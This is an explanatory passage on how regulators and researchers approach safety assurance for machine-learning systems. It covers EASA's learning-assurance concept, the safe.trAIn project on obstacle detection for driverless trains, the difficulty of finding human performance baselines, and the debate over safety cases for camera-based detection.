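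The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) uses the term *learning assurance* for evidence about the data, the training and the finished network. This evidence replaces part of the usual tracing of requirements to program code, which doesn't work for learned functions. The second issue of EASA's concept paper, from March 2024, covers systems that assist people or work in a team with them. In November 2025, EASA opened a consultation on more detailed specifications for trustworthy AI.

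The German research project safe.trAIn (2022–2025) studied how to demonstrate the safety of AI in driverless regional trains, which have to detect people and obstacles on the track. Dong and colleagues mention a principle in French law that a new railway system must be at least as safe as comparable existing ones. To apply it to obstacle detection, engineers would need to know how often human drivers overlook an obstacle. Dong and colleagues had difficulty getting a similar human baseline for their underwater vehicle, because there are few records of how well human divers and remote operators perform.

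As of October 2026, no authority seems to have published an approval based on the metrics described here. Regulators have approved automated cars, though. In December 2021, for example, Germany's Federal Motor Transport Authority approved Mercedes-Benz's Drive Pilot, which drives in motorway traffic jams. But its safety evidence isn't public, so outsiders can't tell which perception metrics the evidence included or how much the approval relied on them.

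A convincing safety case seems possible for simple functions. *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning* describes one from 2021 for a small learned function. The case succeeded because its developers could determine the relevant properties of the model and its surroundings with high certainty. The same paper reports significant debate over whether anyone can make a convincing case for camera-based obstacle detection.
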